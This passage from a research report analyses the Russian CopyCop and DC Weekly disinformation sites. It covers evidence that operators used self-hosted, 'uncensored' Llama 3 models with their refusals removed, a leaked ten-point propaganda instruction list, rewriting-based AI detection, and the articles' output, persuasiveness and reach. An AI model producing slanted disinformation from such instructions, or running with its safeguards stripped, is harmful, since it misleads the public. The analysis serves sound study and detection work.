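| Commentary on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron | Almost none |
| Persona | 81 | An author who claims more than 30 years of expertise | A human author could claim this, though most cases are on one site |
| English in a French article | 42 | "But may be que" | Poor translation, or text from the website's software |

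The commentary is by far the best evidence. One of the study's examples of leaked English is an invitation to subscribe and receive "the latest posts sent to your email". Icard and colleagues suggest that the model reproduced a phrase from its training data, but WordPress uses the same wording in a standard subscription form, and CopyCop's sites generally run on WordPress. The text may therefore have come from the page rather than the model.

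The researchers didn't check Qwen's results against human judgements, and they describe the totals as approximate. Counting only the commentary lowers the share of articles with leaks from 9 to about 4 per cent. That is still several times Linvill and Warren's estimate for DC Weekly, though the two teams searched in different ways. The operators may also have changed to a model that made more mistakes. Recorded Future noted in September 2025 that removing a model's safety restrictions can make it worse at following instructions. On some American sites, the operators published the model's replies to requests for JSON, a format that other programs can read. One reply was a complaint that the text was unclear, with a request for more context.

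The 34 sites without leaks may have been no different from the rest. If leaks were spread at random across 9 per cent of articles, a site with ten articles would still have about a 39 per cent chance of having none. In fact, leaks cluster on certain sites, which makes sites with none even more likely.

#### The ten-point checklist

One article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, began with a list in which the model reported on ten instructions. The model had to extract the article from its source, rewrite it in French and change it while keeping its essence and characters. It couldn't mention other media or anyone who wasn't in the original. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, describe France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, and write positively about Putin.

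The checklist is very good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what the model wrote. The model's output lists a condemnation of Macron and quotes the words "We firmly oppose" as proof. In the published article, those words introduce a criticism of conspiracy theories, and Macron isn't mentioned. The article, which is about an American sex offender, does praise Putin for a "clear-sighted and objective vision".

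Icard and colleagues conclude from the 115 comments that the operators applied a fixed set of instructions across the sites. The comments show that many articles came with political instructions, several of which resemble those on DC Weekly two years earlier. But the researchers present the complete list from only one article, so the other articles may have had shorter or different lists.

#### Style and repeated sentences

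The researchers then tested whether the whole collection looked as if the model had followed such a list. For example, an instruction not to mention other media should reduce quotations. In the average CopyCop article, 11 per cent of sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32 per cent in the Ouest-France group's articles. The CopyCop articles also used more opinion words and vaguer language, and according to one of the sentiment programs, they became more negative towards the end. One article blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening the economic crisis.

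These results fit the checklist, but they don't show that AI wrote the articles. Human propagandists also quote fewer sources and express more opinions than ordinary reporters. The quotation count also includes quotes from anyone, not just from other media.

Repeated sentences are also ambiguous evidence. After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10 per cent of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of articles from the real newspapers. The researchers treat this as a second sign of AI generation, but an LLM that rewords each article should produce fewer identical sentences. The overlap is better evidence that the operators reused finished text across their sites, which they could have done by copying and pasting.

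### The rewriting test

Recorded Future concluded in September 2025 that CopyCop probably used a model from Meta's Llama 3 family. Icard and colleagues tested this with Mao and colleagues' Raidar method, which asks an LLM to rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. LLMs tend to treat AI-written text as already good, so they change it less than human writing. In one example from *Raidar*, GPT-3.5 replaced most of a chatty human review of a burger restaurant but kept much of an AI-written version.

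The measure of change is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit. Longer texts naturally need more edits, so the researchers divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

score = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

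If an article has 1,000 characters, its rewrite is no longer than that, and the two differ by 300 edits, the score is 1 − 300/1,000, or 0.70. If the model made 450 edits to a human-written article of the same length, that article would score 0.55. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

Icard and colleagues used seven models, three that Recorded Future suspected of writing the CopyCop articles and four that it did not. The three suspected models were Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, Dolphin and Lexi, which other developers had altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Each model rewrote every article from both collections seven times, following French prompts such as "Polish this text" and "Rewrite this text". The almost 250,000 rewrites took nearly 670 hours of computing on specialised chips. If a Llama 3 model had written the CopyCop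 articles, the Llama 3 models should have changed them less than they changed the newspaper articles.

| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3 | Yes | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | No | Changed CopyCop articles less, with the largest gap |
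| Zephyr | Mistral | No | Changed CopyCop articles less |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No | Changed CopyCop articles more |

All three suspect models showed the predicted gap, so the test supports the Llama 3 attribution. But it doesn't single out Llama 3, because the other two suspects were Mistral-family models and Mistral itself had the largest gap. Icard and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the operators may also have used a Mistral model or that the two families write similarly. They also say that the results for Qwen and Gemma fit with those models not being suspects, but by the same reasoning, Mistral's result should have made it the main suspect.

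#### How large was the difference?

The difference between the two collections was highly statistically significant, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with about 5,000 articles, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. Averaged over the seven models, whether an article came from CopyCop or a real newspaper accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores (a partial eta squared of 0.022). The gap also varied from model to model, and that effect was only slightly larger (0.032).

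The first figure means roughly that, if the scores in both collections followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen CopyCop article would score higher than a randomly chosen article from the other collection about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The test can therefore detect a difference across thousands of articles, but it can't show whether AI wrote any particular one.

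The collections also differ in several ways besides the use of AI, which adding more articles wouldn't fix. The CopyCop articles are propaganda from 84 fake sites and contain fewer quotations, while the others are mainstream journalism from 12 professional sources. Any of these differences could affect how much a model rewrites, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the influences. A better comparison would include French propaganda written by people, or ordinary news that an LLM had reworded without a political slant. If some of the newspaper articles had involved AI, that would probably have narrowed the gap, so it wouldn't explain the result.

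#### Can rewriting identify a particular model?

Mao and colleagues designed Raidar to tell AI text from human text, and they present its ability to use one model to detect another's output as an advantage. In their experiments, Raidar used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts by several other models, including Meta's Llama 2. A positive result therefore doesn't mean that the rewriting model wrote the text. Raidar performed worst on news among the six kinds of text they tested, with an F1 score of about 60, compared with 95 for computer code.

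*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting can reveal which model wrote a text. The researchers reasoned that a model should make the fewest changes to its own writing. They had six models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, generate news articles from summaries of real *New York Times* stories. They then had candidate models rewrite each text and attributed it to the model that changed it least. The method was right 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than picking one of the six at random.

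Other methods can identify a model. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used the same articles. The winning team trained a classifier on thousands of examples from each model, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 at naming the right one. Versions of the rewriting method scored between 0.05 and 0.09. But the task was easier than a real investigation, because the classifier chose from a known list of models and had been trained on each one's output from exactly the same task. Even so, the fourth-placed team scored only 0.76.

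### The case for Llama 3

Recorded Future relies mainly on evidence from outside the articles. At the Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In a French television interview that June, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running LLMs on one's own computer. A web address linked to him had also displayed the login page of Open WebUI, another program for using such models. This fits earlier reports that Russian military intelligence had helped pay for his AI server.

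His own statement is the best of this evidence because he named the model. He has contradicted himself about owning the websites, but he had no obvious reason to invent this technical detail. Ollama and Open WebUI show only that he probably ran some model himself, since both work with many models besides the one he named, including Mistral's.

On 19 February 2025, a site called Bayou City News published an article containing AI output that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future used this clue to look for an uncensored Llama model with a similar cutoff, and settled on a base model whose knowledge ends in March 2023. The dates don't match exactly, and Recorded Future concedes that the cutoffs models state can be inexact. It then named Dolphin and Lexi because they were the two most popular uncensored versions. Their popularity makes them reasonable guesses but isn't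 evidence that Dougan chose either one.

The leaks leave almost no doubt that the operators used LLMs, but it is less certain which ones. Dougan's statements and the software linked to him make it likely that by 2025 they were running at least one Llama model themselves, and the rewriting test slightly supports this. Neither Recorded Future nor Icard and colleagues can say which version of Llama it was, or whether the French sites used the same model as Bayou City News.

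Investigators could narrow down which model wrote the articles by giving each candidate the ten leaked instructions and a set of suitable news stories, then training a classifier on the output. That would come closer to the conditions in which classifiers have worked well, but the classifier still couldn't identify the real model if it wasn't among the candidates. If the model was self-hosted, no provider would have records showing which one was used.

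## Did AI increase output, and did the articles still persuade?

DC Weekly's operators began using an LLM on 20 September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) compares 22,889 articles that the site published before and after that date, between April and November 2023. Linvill and Warren had previously exposed DC Weekly.

### Why the date matters

The researchers downloaded the site's archive after identifying the operation but before the BBC exposed it in December, so the operators had no public report to react to during these months. WordPress numbers each post, and the sequence suggested that only a handful of articles were missing.

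Wack and colleagues traced every story DC Weekly published before 20 September to another website, and found no more word-for-word copies after that date. The site kept the same name and apparent audience, whereas a comparison with a different fake newspaper that used AI could have reflected different operators or budgets.

But the operators didn't keep a second site running without AI for comparison, so any other change that September could look like an effect of the LLM. They also replaced their main sources around then, and DC Weekly had begun to carry staged false stories on 31 August. The site may have received more money or attention because of this new role. Wack and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other changes inside the operation.

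### The rise in output

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers used the busier part because output fell sharply in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have made the increase look larger.

Wack and colleagues also found a significant jump using a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits separate trends to the weekly totals before and after the cutoff date, then measures the gap between them at that date. The slowdown's effect is harder to avoid in this analysis, because low totals just before the cutoff make the gap larger.

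Nobody has explained the slowdown. The operators may have neglected the old method while they tested the new one. That would fit Dougan's reported boast in mid-2023 that he was using AI to fill the site, at a time when the articles it published were still copies. The operators may also have been short of money or staff for a while, in which case output would have recovered somewhat even without AI.

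Copying an article is even quicker than rewriting it with an LLM, but Wack and colleagues suggest that the LLM increased output because the operators had been short of suitable articles. When they copied, they needed stories that already had the right slant, and the few hyperpartisan sites they used published a limited number and range of them. With an LLM, they could add the slant to a mainstream story or translate one from Russian. Copying Fox News word for word would have produced just as many articles, but they would have lacked the slant and been easy to spot as copies.

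The study's abstract describes the result as "larger quantities of disinformation". But most of the additional articles were filler, so the 2.4-fold rise doesn't mean the operators staged 2.4 times as many false stories.

### Article counts elsewhere in the network

The usual figure for the CopyCop sites other than DC Weekly is 19,000 articles. This is a running total, which Recorded Future gave as the number uploaded "as of March 2024". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* misreports it as "over 19,000 articles per month". A press account in the AI Incident Database correctly gives more than 19,000 articles across 11 websites by the end of March.

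The domain registration dates show how much the mistake exaggerates. Recorded Future lists dates for nine of the sites, and the earliest is 19 January 2024. If publishing began then, the average was about 260 articles a day, or roughly 8,000 a month. The average would be lower if Clear Story, which has no listed date, started earlier.

Even the correct total is surprisingly high for such new sites, which seemed to upload once an hour. If each of the nine sites had published one article an hour from the day it was registered, together they would have had fewer than 8,000 by the end of March. Either many uploads contained several articles, Clear Story was much older than the other sites, or the operators filled the new sites with backdated material.

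By January 2025 Dougan was claiming far more. According to gnidaproject's *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, he told the round table in Moscow that the server in his home wrote almost 90,000 articles a month. That would be about 20 articles a day for each of the roughly 150 websites he also claimed, which is technically plausible. But he had a reason to exaggerate, since he complained about his small budget in the speech, which gnidaproject thought sounded almost like a business pitch.

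| Publisher | Reported count | Approximate daily rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly after the switch | Over 100 a day | Over 100 | Linvill and Warren's count |
| Other CopyCop sites, to March 2024 | 19,000 in total | 260, if they began in mid-January | Recorded Future's count |
| Dougan's server, January 2025 | Almost 90,000 a month | 3,000 | His own claim |
| Pravda websites | At least 3.6 million a year | 10,000 | Figure given by Re: Russia |

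The Pravda websites, part of Portal Kombat, publish more than three times as many articles as Dougan claimed for his server, so an operator who only wants volume doesn't need an LLM to give each article a new slant.

### Measuring the range of subjects

Wack and colleagues also asked whether DC Weekly covered a wider range of subjects after the switch. They used a program called Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They settled on 28 topics and then calculated the entropy of each article, a measure of how evenly it is divided among them:

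H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the article that belongs to one topic, and Σ means adding up the results for all 28 topics. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which the answer could never be positive.) An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0. If 90 per cent of an article is about Ukraine and 10 per cent about crime, its entropy with natural logarithms is −(0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1), or about 0.33. An even split between the two gives 0.69, and an even split among all 28 topics gives 3.33.

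Average entropy was 0.29 before the switch and 0.45 after it. The paper calls the second figure "almost twice" the first, but the increase is about 55 per cent. With natural logarithms, this is like moving from a 92 to 8 split between two topics to an 83 to 17 split, so the typical article was still mostly about one topic. The direction of the change is fairly secure, because the researchers repeated the calculation with between 4 and 48 topics and always found lower entropy before the switch.

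The meaning of the increase is less certain because the researchers calculated entropy for each article and then took the average. This measures how much individual articles mix topics, not how many topics the whole site covers. A newspaper that published one article entirely about football, one about Ukraine and one about tax would have an average entropy of 0, despite its varied coverage. DC Weekly's LLM often added irrelevant remarks about drug companies or American politicians, which could have raised the entropy without widening the choice of news. The rewritten stories were also short, at about 200 words, and LDA tends to spread its estimates over more topics when it has little text.

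The longer list of sources is simpler evidence of greater breadth. After the switch, it included a general news organisation and Russian outlets in translation.

### More guns, crime and foreign news

To find out which subjects had become more common, Wack and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They gave it each article with a statement such as "The text mentions guns", and it returned a score between 0 and 1. They compared the scores from June 2023, when the operators were still copying, with those from October.

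| Statement | Average score, June | Average score, October |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The scores measure the model's confidence, so 0.69 doesn't mean that 69 per cent of the October articles mentioned guns.

The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, could explain some of these changes, since war reports often cover weapons and foreign news. Wack and colleagues also scored every article for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and used a regression to compare the two periods while holding those scores constant. Coverage of guns and crime still increased considerably. They reported this check only for those two topics, so the war may account for much of the rise in international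 news.

The check also covers only two of the subjects in the news that month. A mass shooting in Lewiston, Maine, on 25 October would have increased coverage of guns and crime at any American newspaper. The operators had also started taking most of their stories from Fox News, so they may have copied its focus on crime unintentionally. Wack and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new mix of subjects was deliberate.

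### The survey

Producing more articles would be of little use to the operators if readers found them less convincing. To test whether readers did, Wack and colleagues recruited 892 American adults through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies, and balanced the group by age, gender and political affiliation. They excluded eight people who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, which left 880.

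The researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. They kept to one subject so that the change in topics wouldn't affect the comparison. Each participant read from only one of the two sets, in a layout that matched the original web pages. The researchers had summarised each article's main claim in a sentence, and participants rated their agreement with that claim from 1 to 5. Participants also rated the credibility of the website that published the article.

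Both the older, copied articles and those from the AI period persuaded people, in that readers agreed with the claims substantially more than the baseline group did. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the site's credibility. Readers were no less willing to share the articles from the AI period.

The survey compared older articles, copied from professional writers at outlets such as RT, with newer ones that an LLM had rewritten from other professional work. It did not compare human and LLM versions of the same story, but it found that rewriting didn't make the articles noticeably less persuasive. Because the researchers chose the articles at random, most were probably filler, so the result is weak evidence of how convincing people found the staged stories.

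Since the filler was there mainly to make the site look legitimate, the credibility rating may matter more to the operators than the persuasion result. But participants judged the site from the articles in the survey and didn't browse its archive, where they might have found a leaked prompt.

### What "no significant difference" means

A result is conventionally significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there was no real difference. A non-significant result can therefore mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes this as an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimated that about 81 per cent of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant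 effect may have misread it as showing no effect.

Wack and colleagues come close to this when they write that readers found the site "equally credible" in both periods. Researchers can support such a claim with an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. The researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, preferably before seeing the data. Then they run two tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference that large. Wack and colleagues don't report an equivalence test.

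The published figures allow a rough check of whether credibility was equivalent in the two periods. The difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points out of 100, with a p-value of 0.513. This implies a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points in one direction to 5 in the other. A reader who considers 5 points unimportant can reasonably treat the two periods as equivalent, but not one who cares about a difference of 3 points, which the study wasn't precise enough to rule out.

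### The earlier experiment with GPT-3

Wack and colleagues took their measure of persuasion largely from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which reports a larger experiment run in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Goldstein's team took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three new articles on each subject. Each prompt gave the original's main point in a sentence or two and included three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

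Each of the 8,221 American participants rated the main claims of all six subjects, four without reading anything and the other two after reading an article, either an original or one written by GPT-3. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

| What participants had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
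| GPT-3 article, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, after removing two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 article, from a prompt improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's unedited articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals, but the difference was not significant after a person discarded the two of the 18 that didn't make the intended claim. The best article on each subject written from an improved prompt scored 52.7 per cent, higher than the originals. The psychologist Tom Stafford objects to this comparison in his review of the study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* Dropping the articles that scored badly always raises the average of the rest. The operators of a fake newspaper would also not know in advance which article would score best.

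The original articles were an easy standard to meet, because only 38.7 per cent of readers found them trustworthy and some contained grammatical mistakes.

Two of the three GPT-3 articles about the border wall were significantly less persuasive than the original, while most of the other GPT-3 articles did about as well as their originals. This variation is a reason for caution about the DC Weekly survey, which used only ten articles from each period. A different random ten might have included more weak ones, and the study's error margins account for differences among respondents but apparently not for the choice of articles.

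### Later experiments

In more recent studies, people have mostly found AI-written persuasion about as convincing as human writing. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny and not statistically significant. Results varied a lot between experiments, with the LLM doing better in some and worse in others. Five of the twelve comparisons involved conversations instead of a single text, and the only one about propaganda came from Goldstein and colleagues' study.

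The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive static text, and notes that larger models tend to be more persuasive. Goldstein and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as GPT-3 for a similar reason, but the gains may be small for a newspaper article. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 models of widely varying size and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the one before. If this holds for fake news sites, an operator loses little persuasive power by running a modest model on a home server.

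Readers who know that AI wrote a text may not discount it either. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as paying student-athletes. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written a message did not significantly change this effect, although 92 per cent of those who saw an authorship label believed it. The label described the author as an expert AI model, which gives a better impression than a leaked prompt at the end of a news story.

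An operator might also use an LLM to make one claim seem to come from many people. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw the same post repeated word for word, some saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and a control group saw unrelated posts.

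Neither identical nor reworded posts significantly increased belief in the false claims overall. Compared with the control group, people who saw the reworded posts thought that more of the public agreed with the campaign's broader story. The effect of the identical posts was smaller and not significant, but when Dash and colleagues compared the reworded and identical groups directly, they found no significant difference. The finding is a reason to study networks like CopyCop, whose sites carry reworded versions of the same article, but it doesn't show that rewording makes those articles more persuasive.

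### Reading because someone asked you to

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people read, which DC Weekly's operators could not do. The survey participants had agreed to read, and the researchers excluded those who rushed or didn't pay attention. Someone who comes across one of the operators' articles online can scroll past it, read only the headline, notice that the newspaper is unfamiliar or see a reply that debunks it.

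The questions may also have encouraged agreement. Stafford points out that Goldstein and colleagues gave people an article making a claim and then asked whether they agreed with the claim, while the control group had read nothing. A participant with no strong opinion might reasonably think the claim could be true after just reading it in an article. Answers on a five-point scale straight after reading also don't show whether the belief would last a week or affect a vote. These objections mainly concern the size of the effect, such as the jump from 24 to 47 per cent. They matter less for the comparison between AI and human writing, because both groups of readers answered the same questions under the same conditions.

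Even an accurate figure for persuasion per reader would not show an article's total effect. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this effect also depends on how many people see a message, which varies much more than persuasiveness does. A popular item may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but a very persuasive item is rarely a hundred times as persuasive. For example, an article that persuades 2 per cent of 1,000 readers changes 20 minds, while one that persuades 1 per cent of 100,000 readers changes 1,000.

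By this reasoning, DC Weekly's operators would have gained little from publishing 2.4 times as many articles unless more people also read them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI in politics generally will help most with production, especially for groups with few resources, but that most people will still read little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

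## How many people did the sites reach?

Nobody outside the operation knows how many people read DC Weekly or The Boston Times. CopyCop's operators could count visits to their early sites with Matomo, but investigators have to estimate the sites' reach, mostly from social media.

Accounts of these networks often confuse four measures. The number of articles published measures only the operators' output, and all 19,000 CopyCop articles could have gone unread. Views count how often a platform displayed a post. On X, scrolling past a post adds a view, and seeing it again later may add another. Engagement means likes, replies and shares, which are better evidence of attention if they come from real people. The fourth measure is whether a story changed what people believe or how they vote. Researchers can find that out only by comparing people who saw the story with similar people who didn't.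 Wack and colleagues made this comparison in their survey, but their participants had not come across the articles on their own.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed a way to compare influence operations without measuring beliefs. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale to rate the operations it finds. In *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, a short online lesson from the University of Michigan, he explains why engagement statistics are a poor measure of impact and suggests asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up.

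| Category | How far the operation spreads | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Storm-2035 and Stop News, by OpenAI's own ratings |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Highgrove House story |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | The Cartier story, if paid articles and Russian state media count |
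| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | The Zelensky yachts story |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Possibly the Bucks County ballot video |

CopyCop's ordinary AI-written articles hardly register on this scale, because almost nobody passed them on.

The top category is the hardest to apply. American security agencies responded to the Bucks County video within about a day, but only to say that Russians had made it. Egypt's interior ministry formally denied Storm-1516's claim that Ukraine had murdered an Egyptian journalist, according to the SGDSN report. If such statements count as a policy response, officials can raise an operation's rating by debunking it. The categories also don't measure audience size, since a story that one senator repeats can outrank a video with millions of views.

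An operation's rating also depends on which of its stories an investigator considers. Storm-1516 might rank in Category 5 for the yacht story but much lower for a typical story.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more broadly that the scale suits operations designed to go viral, but not those designed to build relationships with individuals or get information into AI models. Dougan has described getting information into AI models as a reason for publishing so many articles, so the scale could miss part of CopyCop's purpose.

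### The audience for the bulk articles

Recorded Future found almost no sharing of CopyCop's AI-written articles in June 2024. The one exception was Média Alternatif, a new French site that had also published two pieces probably written by people. One included a YouTube video in the style of Storm-1516, and the other was a translation from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Recorded Future expected the AI-written articles to affect the elections less than targeted stories like these.

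Storm-2035 did no better at reaching people. OpenAI found that most of its social media posts had few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 2 because the operators were active on several platforms but real people hadn't picked up their material.

One reason is that a new website has no audience of its own. An expert told VOA (2024) that nobody would know Russian fake sites existed if they weren't promoted on social media. CopyCop's operators seem to have done little to promote their filler.

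AI-made material can attract a large audience on YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels with news-like names, sensational titles and often near-identical videos. The channels published political content in English and Russian. YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel, whereas people find an article on an unknown website only if someone links to it. CopyCop's filler therefore probably did poorly more because of how it was distributed than because it was made with AI.

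### The Highgrove House story

Several prominent social media accounts shared the London Crier's claim that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, and one post received more than 250,000 views in 24 hours, according to Recorded Future.

Other Russian operations helped spread the story. The research group Antibot4Navalny reported that fake accounts tied to Doppelganger promoted it, and VIGINUM found that Doppelganger's outlet RRN promoted it on X in several languages. Portal Kombat's Pravda websites and the Russian embassy in South Africa also shared it. VIGINUM thinks such operations usually repeat Storm-1516's stories because they find them useful, not because Storm-1516's operators ask them to.

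The 250,000 views were of one social media post, not the London Crier's article. Recorded Future doesn't say how many people followed a link to the site, and the post's readers may not have noticed where the story came from.

### The yachts

The story that Zelensky had bought two yachts first appeared in late November 2023 on a YouTube channel with a handful of subscribers and one video. DC Weekly then published photographs of the yachts, Lucky Me and My Legacy, and documents that supposedly proved the sale, according to Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts*, a summary of a BBC investigation. The company selling the yachts called the story false.

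Fact-checkers responded quickly. Swann's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* lists a fact-check dated 1 December, a week after DC Weekly's article, and an Associated Press report three days later that the yachts were still for sale. But Agence France-Presse was still debunking the claim on 19 January.

By then the story had reached Congress. Besides JD Vance, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had spread it, as the historian Timothy Snyder (2024) told a House committee. Mind.ua quotes Vance complaining about Zelensky's ministers buying "bigger yachts". He may have had this story in mind, but the line could also be a general joke about corruption.

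The yacht story can't have caused Vance's position, because he had opposed aid to Ukraine since his 2022 Senate campaign. Congress also approved about $61 billion in aid in April 2024. The story gave opponents of the aid a memorable example, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote in Congress.

### Other staged stories

Linvill and Warren found that most of DC Weekly's twelve staged stories had thousands of shares and tens of thousands of views, and only some reached millions.

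Storm-1516's audiences were often larger in the months before the American election. Clint Watts, who led Microsoft's threat analysis centre, said two of its videos from late August and September 2024 each drew millions of views, according to Security Boulevard's *Russian Disinformation Group Behind Bogus Walz Conspiracy* (2024). One falsely showed Kamala Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally. Salon (2024) reported 7 million views on X for the claim that Harris had injured a woman in a hit-and-run. The video accusing Tim Walz of sexual abuse passed 5 million views on X within 24 hours, according to the SGDSN report.

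Two videos about election fraud had smaller audiences, with hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. One was the Bucks County ballot video. In the other, two supposed Haitian immigrants said they would vote more than once for Harris in Georgia.

VIGINUM thinks the operators had been using AI-generated voices or faces in these stories since at least February 2024, and the Walz video was probably a deepfake. But people still chose each target, invented the plot and arranged the distribution. The operators used AI here to make fake evidence for individual stories rather than to produce articles in bulk.

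The campaigns also paid to reach existing audiences. The person behind the X account that first posted the Haitian video admitted receiving $100 for it from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist living in the Russian consulate in Sydney. *The South African*, a news site that also carried a Manuel Godsin article, acknowledged receiving about 620 euros to publish a claim that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers.

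### What view counts leave out

The largest totals come from NewsGuard. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 34 false claims that Storm-1516 had made about France and Germany since January 2025. The claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and drew 274 million views on X. The two countries together have about 150 million people, many of whom don't use X, so the total must include repeated views, people elsewhere and probably fake accounts.

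Huet and colleagues report that the number of claims and their total views both rose by 50 per cent between the first and second halves of 2025, from 12 claims with 97 million views to 18 with 147 million. The average claim drew about 8 million views in both periods, so the increase came from the operators making more claims.

Two of the claims drew their views from very different numbers of posts. A forged email linking President Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein appeared in 38,000 X posts with 20.4 million views, or about 540 views per post. A story that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had injured an airport worker while flying his plane had 7.8 million views from only 1,410 posts, or about 5,500 per post. Fake accounts may have posted the Macron story thousands of times to almost nobody, or many ordinary people with few followers may have shared it, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

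Fake accounts can inflate a post's view and share counts directly. They can also make the post look popular, so that the platform shows it to more real people. A view count can't separate the two effects, though the platform may be able to do so from its own records. When an influencer is paid to post a story, the followers who see it may be real people, but the post isn't evidence that the story spread on its own.

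Clemson's researchers used another measure, the operation's share of a conversation. According to the SGDSN report, the claim about the murdered Egyptian journalist appeared in 35 per cent of X posts containing "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after its release. The operators evidently got their claim into much of the discussion, but fake accounts can inflate this figure too.

Some of the audience was in Russia. VIGINUM found that the same group of Russian-language channels repeated almost every story on Telegram and other services within days, which supplied material for propaganda inside Russia. A worldwide view count therefore doesn't show how many Americans, Germans or French people saw a story.

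### Did the filler help?

Few people read the filler, but it may have helped the staged stories by making the sites that carried them look real. Linvill and Warren describe DC Weekly's constant supply of articles as one of the most important ways the operators made the site credible. A reader who followed a link to the yachts story would have found it on what looked like an active news site.

Some evidence suggests that the operators still believe in this method. In February 2026, they published the forged Macron email under the name of Victor Cousin, a real reporter at *Le Parisien*. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, a 2026 press article, reports that they had already prepared 91 fake articles under his name to make the story more credible.

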